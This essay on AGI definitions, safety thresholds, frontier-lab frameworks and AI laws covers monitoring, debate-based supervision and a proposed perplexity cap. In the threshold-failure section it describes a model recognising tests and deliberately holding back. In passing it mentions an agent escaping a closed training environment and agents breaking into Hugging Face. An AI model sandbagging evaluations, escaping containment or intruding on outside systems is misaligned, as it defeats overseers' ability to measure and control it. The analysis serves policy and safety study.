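| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tighter security, and a written argument that the model is safe before the company releases it or uses it widely inside Google |

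GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) links this rating to OpenAI's decision in August to slow the model down. OpenAI released Astra first to business customers in a programme called Daybreak and planned a version with extra safeguards for paying ChatGPT users. Both versions block the most advanced hacking abilities.

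Brockman's remarks about AGI at the same launch made no difference to the safeguards. Even if he was wrong, Astra could still attack well-protected systems, and a program that could only hack would have needed the same restrictions.

OpenAI assigned the rating itself, though, and no government had to approve it. American officials examined Astra before its release under a voluntary scheme that gives them access for up to 30 days. Brockman said the officials had not asked for any changes, but The Next Web points out that the release did not need their approval. The European Commission can demand access to a model only after it is on the market.

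### When a level of AGI is useful

Google DeepMind's main paper on the subject, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), prepares for a specific level of AGI, called Exceptional AGI. A system at this level matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Here the definition sets a requirement for safety measures. A company can ask a better programmer to check the code of an AI that is as good as the median professional, but hardly anyone could check the work of one as good as the top 1%, and those few people would not have time to read everything it writes. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems during training, for example by having two copies of a model criticise each other's answers while a person judges. They also want a second line of defence, designed on the assumption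 that this training has failed. Developers would limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they did not trust.

A lower target would have led to a different plan. For Competent AGI, which only matches the median skilled adult, ordinary expert review might be enough for most work. Engineers can therefore use a definition of AGI to decide how strong their safeguards need to be, without anyone having to declare that AGI has arrived. Shah and colleagues favour methods that developers can apply to current models, partly because they do not know how much time is left.

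But the target is an average over many tasks, and abilities are uneven. A model that reaches the top 1% only in programming already needs the stronger kind of supervision for its code. A company that waited for the model to reach that level across all the tasks would introduce this supervision too late.

### Legal triggers

The laws now in force do not depend on AGI either. They rely mainly on breadth, computing power and revenue.

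| Law or bill | What brings a system or company under it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI | "Significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Abilities on a par with the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
| California's SB 53 | A broad model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
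| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same tests as California's |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, although the bill also defines superintelligence |

The EU's term "general-purpose AI" sounds like AGI but requires much less. The legal definition separates general systems from narrow ones by their range of tasks and sets no human standard of skill, so a model that is worse than most professionals at everything can still qualify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough guide, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. They exclude a model that only plays chess or only transcribes speech, however much computing power was used to train it.

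Computing power is easier to calculate, but the EU and California thresholds based on it don't correspond to any known change in what models can do. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of pieces of text the model trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

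The revenue test spares small companies paperwork but is a weak indicator of danger. A startup with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence in its first year, would be exempt from California's heavier duties even if it built the most capable model in the world. Those duties include publishing the thresholds a company uses to judge catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its published framework.

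A few legislative texts name AGI or superintelligence. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. This is a sensible use of the term, because officials can start planning without certifying that any system has achieved AGI.

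The Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that evade human control. Apart from the last condition, this is close to what most writers call AGI, since the system would only have to match people. The awkward definition would cause few problems, because the bill's testing duties depend on computing power instead.

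The Trump administration has since made the vocabulary harder to use in law. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The order does not change existing laws or contracts, but Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards.

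*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". If Congress ever wants to regulate machines that far exceed people, it will probably have to call them something other than "super intelligence".

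### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that would apply to every leading developer. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

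Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, had already described a growing push for a ceiling among the executives, officials and campaigners at a conference in Berkeley in early October. OpenAI added a possible unit for measuring it.

That unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the passage begins "The court" and continues "dismissed the case":

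| Actual next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dismissed | 12.5% | 25% |
| the | 50% | 62.5% |
| case | 25% | 80% |
| All three, multiplied | 1.6% (1/64) | 12.5% (1/8) |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

Because there are three words, the tester takes the cube root of the product, which is 1/4 for Model A, and inverts it to get 4. Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and Model B's to a choice between two. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, here 1.39 and 0.69, and call it the loss.

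*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's abilities draw on what it learns by training to predict text, so perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, tracks progress better than a collection of separate tests. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. The scores cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity's annual improvement rose from roughly 2% to 14%. A regulator tracking perplexity would have seen this acceleration.

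Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on this measure, because OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training, including the training that taught models to reason. If the same regulator had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, it would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to the end of 2025. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too.

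Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into different pieces. If Model A treated "the case" as one piece with a probability of 1/8, its predictions would be as good as before, but the tester would take the square root of 1/64 instead of the cube root, and the model's perplexity would be 8 instead of 4. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, since a model that has read a lot of similar code will do well on OpenAI's test for that reason alone.

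The measure fits the first principle least well, because that principle concerns how smart AI is "relative to people". Language models were better than people at guessing the next word years before they could do most people's jobs, so a human's perplexity would not be a useful limit. Setting a useful one would require finding out which scores go with which dangerous abilities, which means testing for those abilities anyway.

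Constantin also notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI had been more specific about who would check in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, though it admitted that nobody yet knew how to design public oversight of them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the new proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the proposal's present effect, since it does not stop any company from doing anything. But OpenAI has made some sacrifices. It published the scores, and by its own account it temporarily halted work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment.

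Employees of the leading companies had asked for something more practical in July. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

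The headline of ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) slightly overstates what the employees want. They signed a statement calling for the ability to slow down, because they think society may need more time and no company or country wants to slow down alone. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could sign it. The statement does not mention AGI. It describes the danger of AI that automates AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have thresholds for that.

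OpenAI's proposal supplies a possible measure, and the employees want governments to build the means to enforce a limit, but neither specifies when a limit should apply. The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September might be a place to settle that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further its aims. The accord would still leave out any company that chose not to sign.

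### How thresholds can fail

A threshold depends on tests that can show whether a model has crossed it. A successful attack proves that a model can hack, but a capable model may still fail because the testers gave it poor tools. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games similarly depended on the software around it. Adding tests helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if a model recognises tests and holds back, it may do so in all three, which would keep the chance of missing the ability near 20%.

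In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help with biological weapons, so it sensibly applied stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. Under this approach, the developer must show that an ability is absent. This becomes more burdensome as models improve, because harmless models will trigger safeguards too.

Companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, and it lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Some revisions are improvements, and OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company that judges whether a revision is an improvement also wants to release the model. *Definitional alignment before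 capability alignment* compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if it is technically sound. California requires large developers to publish and explain any important change within 30 days, but it does not forbid them from weakening their rules.

Some harms may never cross a threshold. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and businesses look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, that incentive weakens, and people could lose much of their influence even if no model does anything a safety test would flag. The argument is speculative, since voters and courts also restrain governments, but existing rules would not detect the process. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or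 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Shah and colleagues leave such harms out of their technical plan because they think dealing with them depends mainly on institutions.

For such harms, a government would do better to watch the economy than to test models. It could publish the share of working hours and wages that AI has taken over in each occupation, and tie retraining money or tax changes to those figures. This would use the same kind of evidence as OpenAI's original definition of AGI, but nobody would have to decide what counts as "most" work, because support could grow with AI's share.
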